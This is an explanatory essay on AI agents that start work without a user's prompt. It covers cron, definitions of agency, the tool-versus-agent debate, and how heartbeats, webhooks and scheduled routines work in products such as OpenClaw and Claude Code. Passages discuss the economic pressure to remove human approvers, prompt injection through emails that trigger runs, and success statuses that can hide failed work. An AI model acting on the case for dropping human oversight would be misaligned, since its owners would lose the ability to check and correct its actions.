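# Software agents that act without a user's prompt, and how far they already do economic work

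## Does a computer only ever wait for its user?

Most people know artificial intelligence as a chatbot, in which a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it) writes an answer only when they type something. A clock, an incoming email or another program can also start an AI system. Some systems started this way now trade securities, buy goods or run small shops. Computer scientists call such a system an agent: a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. Agents are older than today's language models. AI researchers began studying them in earnest in the late 1980s, and by the mid-1990s they were arguing about what the word should cover.

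A trigger is whatever starts a run of a program. A prompt is the text that makes a language model produce output, and either a person or a program can write one.

Computers don't ordinarily wait for a user before acting, although it is nearly right to say that language models do. People may doubt that an AI system would ever act by itself because it is software on a computer, and a personal computer seems to do nothing until someone types. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on The Tucker Carlson Show (2025) that chatbots "don't do anything unless you ask". In *Standby –> Intervention*, Seth Godin (2026) also describes web pages and chatbots as on standby, but he predicts that this will change because AI systems "will notice and intervene before we ask them to". Both men assume that computers ordinarily wait for their users.

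### What an idle computer is doing

A processor works through one instruction after another, but the devices attached to it can break into that sequence with an electrical signal called an interrupt. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves its place in the program it is running, runs a short operating system routine for that device, and then resumes the program. Key presses, data packets arriving at the network card and the ticks of a hardware timer all reach the processor as interrupts. The operating system uses the timer to divide the processor's time among programs.

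A processor waits in the sense that it halts to save power when no program needs it. Any interrupt ends the halt, whether it comes from the keyboard or another source. On a machine that nobody is using, the interrupts come from clocks and networks.

Operating systems also run background services, which Unix programmers call daemons. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) describes these as programs that monitor a software environment and modify it as conditions change. Its example is xbiff, a small Unix program that checks a user's incoming mail without being asked and puts an icon on the screen when a message arrives.

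The daemon most relevant here is cron, the Unix scheduler. According to the *cron(8) minix man page*, the manual entry for one small Unix-like system, cron "runs forever, sleeping most of the time", and checks a table for work once a minute. Each line of the table has five fields for the time (minute, hour, date, month and weekday), followed by a command. A line that begins with a zero and four asterisks runs its command at the start of every hour. Vixie, Mašláňová, Dean and colleagues (2013), in *cron(8)*, document the Linux version, which the system's start-up scripts launch and which mails the output of each job to the job's owner. This version also adjusts for daylight saving, so that a user doesn't have to be present to do it. If the clock jumps forward an hour, cron immediately runs the daily jobs that fell into the missing hour, and if the clock goes back, cron avoids running them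 twice.

A line in cron's table is a standing instruction, which a person gives once and which applies to many later runs. Each is an unattended run, which starts and finishes with no person present to approve its steps. A person is still involved, because someone wrote the line, perhaps years ago, that the machine carries out every night.

### What a language model does between calls

A language model itself comes closer to only waiting for its user. A model is a very large file of numbers and a procedure for using them. When a prompt arrives, the server splits it into tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word), runs them through a long series of multiplications, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end. Then the work for that prompt stops, and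 the numbers in the file are unchanged. The server may store some intermediate results so that a follow-up takes less computation, but no process keeps working on the question. When a chatbot appears to remember the last message, it is usually because the software has sent the earlier conversation again along with the new message.

Altman's remark holds for the model except for the word "you", because a model needs a caller but the caller need not be a person. A scheduled cron job could run a script that reads an inbox, pastes the new messages into a prompt, sends the prompt to a model and files the replies. The model processes the script's prompt in the same way as any other text.

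Engineers call the ordinary software around a model its harness. The harness calls the model, runs its tools and stores its memory. It can also have a timer that fires at fixed intervals (a heartbeat) or receive messages from other services when something happens (a webhook). Either one lets the system start work with nobody present, though the model still does nothing between calls. The consultancy EY now warns company boards about a "heartbeat-enabled AI world", in which the main risk has shifted from a model's output to a system's actions. Whether a system waits for its user therefore depends on the harness, which a programmer can change in an afternoon.

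### Where the line around "agent" falls

A nightly backup runs on a timer, but that alone does not make it an agent. Two definitions from the mid-1990s differ on what else a program needs to count as one.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, list four properties of an agent. An agent has autonomy, meaning it operates without the direct intervention of people or other agents and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language. It has reactivity, meaning it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes. It also has pro-activeness, meaning it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals as well as responding to events. They call this the weak notion of agency, to distinguish it from a stronger one that adds beliefs, intentions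 and obligations. They suggest picturing an agent as "a kind of UNIX-like software process" with these four properties, which makes it similar to a daemon.

But an agent differs from a daemon, mainly because it is pro-active. In a paper three years later with Katia Sycara, Jennings and Wooldridge argue that thermostats and daemons are autonomous, since they sense an environment and act on it without anyone's intervention, but are not agents, because they cannot act flexibly to meet their objectives. For example, xbiff puts up an icon whatever the new message contains. The same paper uses MYCIN, a well-known expert system, to illustrate the opposite failing. Much like a plain chatbot, MYCIN got its information through a user who served as a middleman, and it gave advice to a third party without acting on anything.

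In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) review ten definitions then in circulation before offering their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system within and part of an environment that senses the environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. This agenda can include goals that a designer built in. A thermostat therefore qualifies, since it heats the room and then measures the temperature of the room it has heated. Franklin and Graesser recognize that this result is strange and accept it.

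Their standard example of a program that is not an agent is payroll software, which fails their definition in two ways. Its output does not normally affect its later input, and it does not persist over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". In discussing IBM's definition, which required only some degree of independence, they ask what we should say of a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month". They do not answer, but their own definition suggests that such a program would still not be an agent. Calling itself might make it persistent, but paying this month's salaries does not alter the timesheets it will read next month.

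A language model that answers one prompt and stops is like the payroll program. If the same model runs in a harness that carries out its outputs as commands and feeds the results into the next prompt, the system as a whole affects what it will later sense. The model is then a subroutine of that system, and Franklin and Graesser remark that an agent's subroutines need not be agents themselves. Because the model can choose steps that no programmer wrote down, the system has a much better claim than xbiff to the flexibility that Jennings and colleagues require.

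None of this yields a sharp boundary, and few of the people involved thought it would. Franklin and Graesser quote with approval Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which calls the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems". *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, also reviews several kinds and levels of agency. Whether a system is an agent is too coarse a question for someone who wants to know what it will do while its owner is asleep.

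### Four separate questions

The table shows, for five systems, what typically starts a run, who sets the goal, who approves each action, and how long the system works before a person steps in.

| System | What starts a run | Who set the goal | Who approves each action | How long it works before a person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The temperature crosses a threshold | The resident, by turning the dial | Nobody | Months, until someone turns the dial again |
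| Cron job | The clock | The person who wrote the line | Nobody; the owner may read the output later | Indefinitely, one scheduled run after another |
| Trading algorithm | A change in prices | The firm that runs it | Nobody, within limits that the firm sets beforehand | Often a whole trading session, with staff able to stop it |
| Chatbot | The user's message | The user | The user, who decides what to do with the answer | One reply |
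| Language-model agent on a timer | The clock, through the harness | The person who wrote the standing instruction | Depends on the harness: a person, for all actions or some, or nobody | From one short run to many days |

The comparison with the personal computer concerns only the first column, which shows that the chatbot is the one system of the five that needs a person to start each run.

The second column has a person in every row, and none of these systems came up with its own purpose. The language-model agent differs from the cron job in how much the person left open. A cron job runs the same command each night, which its owner could have read in advance. Someone who instructs an agent to "keep my travel bookings in order" has decided little about what the agent will do on a given day.

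"Nobody" in the third column is less of a concern for a cron job than for a language-model agent. The cron job's owner in effect approved every action by writing it down, while the agent's owner approved only a sentence of instructions. Designers therefore add approval steps, where an agent must stop until a person agrees.

An old example shows how the answers can differ within one system. Wooldridge and Jennings open their paper with imagined scenes from the future. In one, a conference accepts a researcher's paper, and the researcher's digital assistant sees the email and, "without prompting", consults databases about travel. A little later it shows the researcher a summary of the cheapest and most convenient options. The email started the run and nobody approved the searches, but the assistant worked only briefly, bought nothing and left the choice to the researcher. It is therefore self-starting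 on the first question and quite cautious on the third. The reverse is also possible, since a user can start an agent with a typed message, approve everything in advance and leave it alone for the day.

### Can people keep AI as a tool?

Perhaps designers should make software wait for its user. The best-known argument for something like this is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The institute hoped to give such a machine a goal that was safe to maximise. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a very good team tried this and believed it had succeeded, and he suggested building a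 machine that does not act.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and then shows the user that action and its likely consequences. An agent makes the same calculation but then executes the action. Karnofsky argues that wherever a programmer can separate calculation from execution, the programmer can also replace execution with display, and he thought this true of most or all modern software. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson answered aloud on television, but it could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead. He concluded that an AGI in tool form would be extraordinarily useful and far safer, and that it "ought to be our default picture".

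This claim is about the third question, not the first. People who call AI "just a tool" often mean both that it waits for its user and that it does not act, but either can be true without the other. A map program that worked out the route to the office at seven every morning and displayed it unasked would still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and an agent that booked flights only when its owner told it to would still be an agent.

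Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use the institute's safety theories, so the right response was to stop such people with security measures. That may be a good answer to the institute, but it does not show that few people will be so reckless.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that nearly everybody will let software act on its own, and that recklessness has little to do with it. Its first argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its parts. If a person takes a share h of the time each decision needs, even infinitely fast software can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency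 trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast while the overseer stays. Removing the person speeds up the process by a factor of 1/(1 − h), and this gain grows as the software improves. If the software takes one second and the person nine, perfect software would make the process about 1.1 times as fast, while removing the person would make it 10 times as fast. Once the software needs only a tenth of a second, removing the person makes the process 91 times as fast.

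Gwern makes a similar case about errors. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the human partner at first contributed a lot. By around 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Overseers also lose the skills they need to catch the machine's errors, and their approval then becomes a formality. People also seldom want advice for its own sake, and a driver who asks for a route wants to reach the destination.

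Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and what to look up. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to learn when declining is wise. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and superhuman strength by playing against itself.

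This second argument seems weaker as a reply to Karnofsky. AlphaGo took its actions inside a simulated game, during training. One could train a system that way and still have it only display a recommended move afterwards, so the argument bears more on how to train an AI than on who should approve its actions. Two related points are harder for a defender of tools to answer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of AI, says that systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends it. The short post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool looking for the best plan must count itself among its owner's resources, and that the best plan may well be to let it act.

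Karnofsky's position depends on three assumptions. The first is that choosing an action can be separated from executing it, which is true of language-model agents. The model produces text that describes an action, and nothing happens until the harness carries it out, so a programmer can add an approval step in between. The second, that the display tells a person enough to judge by, is more doubtful. Google Maps scores its routes on distance and likely traffic, whereas a language model offers a plan with an explanation that may omit a drawback its user would care about. The third is that owners will leave execution switched off, or that someone else will make them. That forecast has held up poorly. AI development "increasingly draws upon" the capacity of systems to act, according to *Agency in Humans and AI*, and *If Anyone Builds It* explains that agents make business sense and users want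 them. However, Karnofsky's forecast was about AGI, and his claim that tools are safer could be true even if nobody settles for them.

Gwern's economic argument also depends on three conditions: the person must be a real bottleneck, the agent must not be "considerably worse" than the tool, and the savings must outweigh legal constraints and fear of a rare catastrophe. He grants that regulation and such fears can slow adoption, and his list of further reading includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win on economic grounds. The conditions hold to different degrees in different trades. A firm that buys and sells shares within microseconds cannot have a person approve each order. But someone buying a sofa can spend ten seconds checking the price before an agent pays, since the delay hardly matters when delivery is three weeks away.

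## How is a language model made to run with no user present?

The first popular programs to run a language model without a person typing each prompt appeared in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released AutoGPT at the end of March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI a few days later. Both programs sent their prompts to OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, which had come out about two weeks earlier.

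In AutoGPT and BabyAGI, a person wrote the first prompt and the software generated all the later ones. An AutoGPT user entered a name, a role and up to five goals for the agent. The program then prompted the model for a plan, some criticism of that plan and one command from a fixed list, such as searching the web or writing a file. It carried out the command, added the result to a new prompt and asked for the next command. By default the user approved each command with a keystroke. A "continuous mode" removed this step and came with a warning that the agent might run forever. BabyAGI, which was about a hundred lines long, cycled through three prompts that had the model carry out the top task on a list, suggest new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list.

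Neither was very useful. Users reported agents that repeatedly ran the same search, or kept making plans and never finished anything. This was partly because GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the harness had to drop or condense older results, and a model whose prompt does not mention a failed attempt will often suggest it again. The model was also the only judge of its own work, so it could write a poor market report and decide that the report was finished. At GPT-4's launch price of 3 cents per thousand input tokens, a full prompt cost about 24 cents, so a hundred of them cost about $24, whether or not the agent made progress.

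It is hard to say how much the loop was at fault and how much the models were too weak for it. The loop is still in use. *Claude Code Docs*, the index to the manual for Anthropic's coding agent, lists a /goal command that keeps the agent working until it meets a condition the user has set. The agent also stops if a model judges the condition impossible, or if it hits an error that the user has to fix. This is close to AutoGPT's continuous mode, but with better ways to stop and a much stronger model. A programmer can also choose a condition that software can check, such as all the tests passing.

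AutoGPT still needed somebody to type a goal and leave the program open, and the work ended when the program closed. To run with no user present, a system also needs a trigger that starts it without a person, and files that remain after the run ends.

### One run from start to finish

Suppose a woman has told an agent to watch her inbox for anything urgent and then gone to lunch. At half past twelve, a timer in the harness fires. Before the model is called, ordinary code checks whether the run should go ahead, since the agent may be busy with another job or she may have set quiet hours.

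The harness then assembles a prompt. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions and opens every conversation. Descriptions of the available tools follow, then stored notes about the owner and perhaps the whole earlier conversation. The user's message would normally come last, but the user has written nothing, so the harness puts stored text there instead, such as an instruction to check the inbox. The prompt has to contain everything specific to this run, including today's date.

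The model's reply may be ordinary prose or a request, in a set format, to use a tool. In this example, the first reply is a request to list the unread mail. The harness checks that the owner allows this, fetches the list, adds it to the prompt and calls the model again. The second reply is a request for the full text of a message from an airline. The harness fetches that too and calls the model a third time. The model then writes that tomorrow's flight now leaves two hours earlier. The run has used two tool calls and three model calls, with a longer prompt each time.

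The harness can send the last reply to the owner's phone, save it as a draft or throw it away. Because the model keeps nothing, the harness must also save whatever later runs will need, perhaps by keeping the transcript, adding a line to a notes file or recording the time of the check. If no record shows that the alert went out, the owner may well get the same alert every half hour until she reads the email. After saving this information, the harness sets the next timer and the run ends.

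Ordinary code can do much of the work in an unattended run. In one recipe from Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron*, a guide to the company's Hermes Agent, a Python script fetches a web page and identifies what has changed before the model runs, so the model only has to reason about the change.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's files and to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes how the program runs a model on a timer. By default, it does this every 30 minutes, or every hour if the owner connects to Anthropic's models with an account login. Each time, OpenClaw sends the model a short message telling it to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md if there is one, to follow it strictly, not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and to reply "HEARTBEAT_OK"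 if nothing needs attention.

OpenClaw sends this text word for word as the user message, so the model still receives a prompt, but from a program instead of a person. OpenClaw's chat window hides these heartbeat prompts from the history, although the underlying transcript can still contain them. An owner who scrolls back sees a message from the agent with no prompt above it, and could reasonably think the agent sent it unprompted.

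HEARTBEAT.md is a text file that serves as the agent's checklist. The sample version has three instructions: look quickly through the inboxes for anything urgent, make a light check-in with the owner during the day if nothing else is pending, and note what is missing whenever a task is stuck. OpenClaw advises owners to keep the list short and "safe to consider every 30 minutes". The agent can edit the file if its owner asks, and the owner can add a line to the heartbeat prompt telling the agent to replace the checklist when it becomes outdated. Because the agent can change its own standing instructions in this way, an owner who never opens the file may not know what they are.

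HEARTBEAT_OK keeps the agent from bothering its owner 48 times a day. If a reply starts or ends with the word, OpenClaw removes the word, then discards the whole reply if 300 characters or fewer remain. The word has no effect in the middle of a reply. OpenClaw would therefore discard a warning such as "HEARTBEAT_OK, but your flight has moved to 7 a.m.", which is why alerts in OpenClaw are supposed to leave the word out. A new owner may also hear nothing because the default setting runs the heartbeat but delivers no messages to outside chat apps, so the owner has to choose where alerts should go.

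Many timer ticks do not lead to a model call. OpenClaw skips the run outside the active hours set by the owner, and postpones it while other work is under way. Setting those hours from 08:00 to 08:00 prevents all heartbeats instead of allowing them all day. OpenClaw also skips the run if HEARTBEAT.md exists but contains only blank lines, headings or comments. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* consists of two comments so that an untouched file triggers no model calls. If the owner deletes the file, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do. The checklist can give each task its own interval, such as 30 minutes for the inbox and two hours for the calendar, and OpenClaw does not call the model when no task is due.

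Some of this has changed since July. According to OpenClaw's current overview, *Automation*, the heartbeat still runs every 30 minutes by default, but it is now one job in a scheduler that also handles reports and reminders. It works from a small scratch area and still skips the run when that area is empty. The overview doesn't mention HEARTBEAT.md. The project now recommends a separate job for any check with its own timetable and keeps the heartbeat for general monitoring. It has also dropped an experiment in which OpenClaw picked out follow-ups from conversations and raised them during a heartbeat. An owner who wants a reminder must now create one, which moves a little of the goal-setting back to the person.

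The current version of OpenClaw can also start a run when an email arrives. This creates a new risk, because a stranger could start the agent by sending an email and supply some of the text it reads. That text might contain commands that the model mistakes for its owner's, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenClaw limits which senders can start a run and has an isolated session read the message.

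Other developers use much the same design. In Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a timer again sends the agent text as an ordinary user message. This heartbeat never interrupts work in progress, and messages from the user always go first. If the computer was off for several intervals, the agent gets one heartbeat when it comes back on, rather than one for each interval missed.

### Claude Code's routines

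Claude Code is a coding agent that reads and edits a program's files and runs commands. Anthropic's post *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (14 April 2026) announced a way to run it on the company's servers, so that work continues when the user's laptop is closed. Developers had already been doing this with cron jobs and servers they maintained themselves. A routine is a saved prompt together with the code repositories (project folders with their full history) and outside services the agent may use.

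Routines are now called scheduled tasks, which is slightly misleading because a schedule is only one of three things that can start them. Anthropic lets a schedule start a task at most once an hour. Another program can also start a task by sending a message and a secret token to the task's own web address. This is called the API trigger, after the "application programming interface" through which programs call one another. The third kind of trigger is an event, such as a colleague proposing a change, on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. One task can have all three kinds of trigger.

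In one of Anthropic's examples, a company's monitoring software detects too many errors and starts the task by sending the text of the alert to its address. Claude looks up where the program failed, compares this with recent changes to the code and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that others can accept or reject. The engineer on call can then review the suggested repair. A person still decides whether to accept it, although no one started the run or wrote its last prompt.

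The text that starts a task has less authority here than in OpenClaw. Claude treats the saved prompt as its assignment, but the trigger proves only that someone with access to the account stored the prompt earlier. The prompt therefore does not count as live input from the user and cannot approve anything during the run, even if it says "I agree to whatever you need to do". The text of an alert has even less authority. It is labeled as untrusted data, and Claude is to ignore instructions inside it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. The label matters if the token leaks, because anyone with the token can send text.

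Anthropic has changed its rules on approval within the year. In June 2026, its *Automate work with routines* said there were "no approval prompts during a run", and Claude could use every tool of a connected service without asking, including tools that change data. A new run on Anthropic's servers now normally starts in what the company calls auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the owner. Some actions still need a person's approval, such as those the owner has set to always ask. The run also stops and waits for an answer if the classifier blocks too many actions.

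So each action can be approved by a person, by nobody, or by another model. Having another model approve actions probably catches some mistakes that the June version let through, but it also means that a task set for three in the morning may be waiting for an answer when its owner gets up.

The owner can also limit the run before it starts. Claude works only in the repositories that the owner selects. The run's network settings determine which websites it can reach, and the default list covers mainly sites needed for building software. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as Slack, are the weak point, because a new task includes all of them unless the owner removes some. Whatever Claude does through them appears under the owner's name. In June, unless the owner changed a setting, Claude could save its work only to new branches (separate lines of development) with names beginning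 "claude/". It still does so by default, but the saved prompt can now direct it elsewhere, so an owner who wants a firm barrier must set one up on GitHub.

When the run ends, the owner sees a status, but a successful one does not mean that Claude did the job. In June, a green mark meant that the session had started and ended without an infrastructure fault. The current equivalent, "Succeeded", means that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. A run that lacked a tool or could not reach a website it needed can still count as a success, and the owner has to open the transcript to find out. Anthropic has also added a way to ask about past runs, and gives the example "why did my nightly review do nothing this morning?"

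Runs can also fail to start. If the link to GitHub expires, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off. GitHub events beyond an hourly limit don't start runs, and a task won't run if its owner has used up the subscription's allowance and has no extra credit. A chatbot's user would notice at once that no answer had come, but nobody is waiting for an unattended run, so a failure can go unnoticed for days.

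### Agents that sleep between events

OpenClaw adds a timer to an assistant that its owner also chats with, and Claude Code opens a new session for most runs. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and programs on its own network of servers, built its system around the agent's identity. Its *Long-running agents* describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes", each with a name and its own small database. After about two minutes with nothing to do, an agent goes to sleep and uses no computing power. A web request, an email, a stored alarm, a person opening the agent's page or a call from another program wakes it. The platform finds the agent by name, loads its data and passes it the event.

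When the agent sleeps, it keeps everything in its database, including the schedule of future alarms, but loses variables in memory, running timers and half-finished web requests. The same losses occur if the server crashes or Cloudflare updates it in the middle of a job, so the programmer is supposed to save a checkpoint before each expensive step. After a crash, the agent can continue from the last checkpoint, but only if the programmer has written the code that decides how.

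Cloudflare's main example is a project-management agent that exists for weeks or months. When it starts a set of automated tests that take 20 minutes, it tells the testing service to send the result to the agent's web address, saves the job's number in its database and goes to sleep. If the service cannot call back, the agent sets an alarm to check after a minute, and then checks at longer intervals, up to ten minutes. The agent can wait for a person's approval in the same way. This matters for the economic case against human overseers, because the agent ties up no server while it waits, even if the approval takes two days.

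Waking the program is fairly easy, but restoring the model's line of reasoning is much harder. When the test result arrives twenty minutes later, the prompt that led to the tests is gone from memory. Cloudflare offers three remedies. The agent can send the model the whole conversation again, which is simple but means processing all of it a second time. It can write itself a short note before going to sleep, saying what it was doing and what to do if the tests pass or fail. Or it can keep a written plan, so that the prompt only has to tell the model that it is on step 3 of 7, running the tests, and that the result has just arrived. Cloudflare considers the plan the most robust of the three, and a person can also read and approve it beforehand.

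An event can also arrive twice, because a service that sends a webhook may resend it if it cannot confirm that the first one got through. An agent that acted on both would do the job twice. Cloudflare therefore lets the programmer attach a key to a job so that the second message does not start it again. This is essential when the job is an order or a payment, though less important for a status report.

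Cloudflare's argument for its design is largely about cost. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 are running at any moment, whereas giving each agent its own server would mean paying for 10,000 servers. The arithmetic is right, but Cloudflare sells this service, and the comparison is weak because one ordinary server can run scheduled jobs for a great many agents, using a decades-old tool such as cron. The design also saves money only on servers, since in either case a sleeping agent makes no model calls and its tokens cost the same once it wakes.

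### What it costs to check

Tokens can cost more than the server. A heartbeat every 30 minutes means 48 runs a day. OpenClaw estimates that a run uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history, but only 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session with no history. The table shows the daily cost at $2 per million input tokens, excluding the model's output and any discount for caching (reusing text the provider has recently processed).

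| Heartbeat setting | Runs a day | Input tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, full history | 48 | 4.8 million | $9.60 |
| Every 30 minutes from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., full history | 26 | 2.6 million | $5.20 |
| Every hour, full history | 24 | 2.4 million | $4.80 |
| Every 30 minutes, fresh session | 48 | 96,000 to 240,000 | $0.19 to $0.48 |

The setting in the first row costs about $3,500 a year, and the one in the last row costs between $70 and $175. If an agent on the first setting found one useful thing a day, each would cost $9.60. The real figure could be higher because each tool call leads to another model call, so a run that reads three emails one at a time may send the history four times. It could be lower because caching can make the repeated text much cheaper, but some caches expire within minutes, before the next half-hourly run.

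A fresh session is often the obvious choice, but in it the agent can't see the earlier conversation. If the owner said that morning to ignore the airline because she had already rebooked, and nobody saved that in a file, the next heartbeat may warn her about the flight again. Using a cheaper model is another way to save money, but in the July version of OpenClaw, a heartbeat could leave the small model in place for the owner's next message, in a conversation that might be too long for it.

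An event trigger runs the agent only when something happens, which avoids the cost of checks that find nothing. If five messages arrive in a day and each starts one run with the full history, the agent uses 500,000 tokens, which cost $1. But an event trigger can't respond when an expected event doesn't happen. No webhook arrives when a supplier doesn't reply, so an agent that chases late replies also needs a timer.

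### What "continuous" means

Each of these agents works in frequent separate runs joined by stored files, even when it is described as always on or working continuously. As Cloudflare puts it, an agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently". If a heartbeat starts every half hour and takes a minute, the model works for 48 minutes a day. OpenClaw stops a heartbeat after ten minutes unless the owner has set a different limit, so half-hourly heartbeats take up at most eight hours a day by default. An urgent email that arrives a minute after a heartbeat waits 29 minutes for the next one.

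An agent's continuity from one run to the next comes mostly from the notes saved in its files. An owner could switch to a different company's model between runs and the new model would continue from the same notes, while even the same model would have to start over without them. Nous Research warns that its scheduled jobs begin with no memory of the current chat, so the owner has to include any context a job needs in its prompt.

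Mistakes in the notes also last. If one run wrongly records that the owner approved a refund, every later run that reads the note may treat the approval as a fact, which is one way small errors grow over many runs. But a person can open a notes file, see the mistake and delete it, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers inside a model.

To stop an agent like this, the owner has to remove whatever would start its next run. Closing the chat window is not enough, since there is no single process to end. In the July version of OpenClaw, setting the interval to zero turns off the heartbeat, but a scheduled job or webhook that the owner set up months ago and has forgotten can still start the agent.

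## What do always-on assistants do unasked, and how well do they judge it?

OpenClaw's heartbeat works through a checklist, and Claude Code's scheduled tasks run a saved prompt, so the owner has mostly said what to look for. The assistants that the biggest AI companies released in 2026 also try to infer what their users need. Researchers call such agents proactive, meaning that they offer or do things the user has not asked for.

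### The assistants of 2026

Google's Gemini Spark appeared in May, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots in September, and Anthropic's Claude Duet in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, Muse has drawn millions of downloads, though downloads don't measure use. Muse can also shop for its users, but some online shops block it. CNA describes Dots as always-on agents that pursue a user's goals across apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so a person still supplies the goal. News of a European launch for Dots came on 3 December.

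Duet is open to far fewer people so far. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list it on 21 October as a research preview for subscribers to the paid Pro and Max plans. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* adds that only people in the United States can join, and that Anthropic admits them in waves from a waiting list.

The Duet agent responds to typed or spoken messages, but it also runs on a schedule. Each morning it sends a brief on the most important items in the user's email, calendar and other connected apps. Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?* reports that it then checks those accounts every few hours. According to Inc. Russia, it doesn't check constantly because that would soon use up the user's subscription allowance. Between briefs, Duet writes only when it finds something that seems to need attention, and the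 user can change what it reports and how often.

Like Claude Code's scheduled tasks, Duet runs in the cloud, where it has its own computer and web browser. Anthropic's examples of Duet's work include finding unpaid invoices and drafting messages to the customers who owe the money. The table shows what Duet may do without the user.

| Action | Does Duet need the user's approval? |
|---|---|
| Reading connected accounts, writing the brief, preparing drafts | No |
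| Sending a message, making a payment, signing a document, deleting something | Yes; Duet shows the proposed action and waits |
| Passing on health or personal financial information | Yes; the user must explicitly tell it to |
| Passing on card numbers or identity document numbers | Duet is supposed to refuse |
| Trading securities, moving money between accounts | Anthropic bars these even if the user approves |

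The classifier that guards Claude Code also checks Duet's actions. When Duet buys something through Stripe's Link wallet, it pays with a virtual card, so it never handles the user's real card details. The user also confirms the expense. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* mentions another useful rule, that only the user can mark a task as complete. AutoGPT had no such rule.

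Anthropic admits that the preview can misread conversations and misjudge urgency, which is a fairly serious flaw because judging urgency is much of what Duet does unasked. Better judgment would probably require more information about the user, but CBS News notes that some security professionals advise people to limit what they share with agents like this one. If a user follows that advice and connects only a calendar, the assistant will miss an email canceling a meeting.

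### Scheduled tasks and guessed needs

Much of what agents do unattended is work that someone requested. *Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's page for its office-work tool, invites users to schedule a task "for any cadence, and it runs unattended". Someone who schedules a sales report for every Monday has already decided that it should be written. The report may still be bad, but the agent doesn't have to guess whether to write it.

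Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, say that always-on agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes still work largely in this way.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June for the workplace chat service Slack, follows up on threads or tasks that people have forgotten (Fortune, 2026). It has to guess from silence that somebody forgot. Colleagues may have settled the matter by phone, and a reminder in a public channel is then a small nuisance to everyone who reads it.

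Users also sometimes tell an agent what to do but leave it to recognize when. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they have been approved. If people later discuss revising the slides, the agent should recall the request but not act on it yet. It should share the slides when it receives notice of the approval, and it must not send them again when somebody else mentions them afterward. An ordinary search of the agent's notes would find the request on all three occasions.

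A product can combine all of these. For example, Duet sends its morning brief on a schedule but chooses the contents by guessing what matters that day.

### When is it worth acting unasked?

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft computer scientist Eric Horvitz, gave what has become the standard answer to when software should act unasked. It proposed that the software calculate the expected value of acting. Suppose a wanted action benefits the user by B and an unwanted one harms the user by C, both compared with doing nothing. If the agent estimates a probability p that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p is greater than C/(B + C).

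An agent might consider reminding a user to renew a passport. An unnecessary reminder takes a moment's attention, so let C be 1, and let a needed one be worth 4. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. The agent should send the reminder even if it is probably unnecessary, as long as the probability that it is needed is above 0.20, because one useful reminder makes up for four useless ones.

The result is very different for a purchase. Suppose the agent could reorder $60 worth of printer ink, which would save the user $5 worth of time if the ink is wanted and waste $60 if it is not. With C at 60 and B at 5, the threshold is 60/65, or about 0.92, so an agent that is 90% sure should not place the order. If it placed ten such orders, nine would save $45 in total and the tenth would waste $60.

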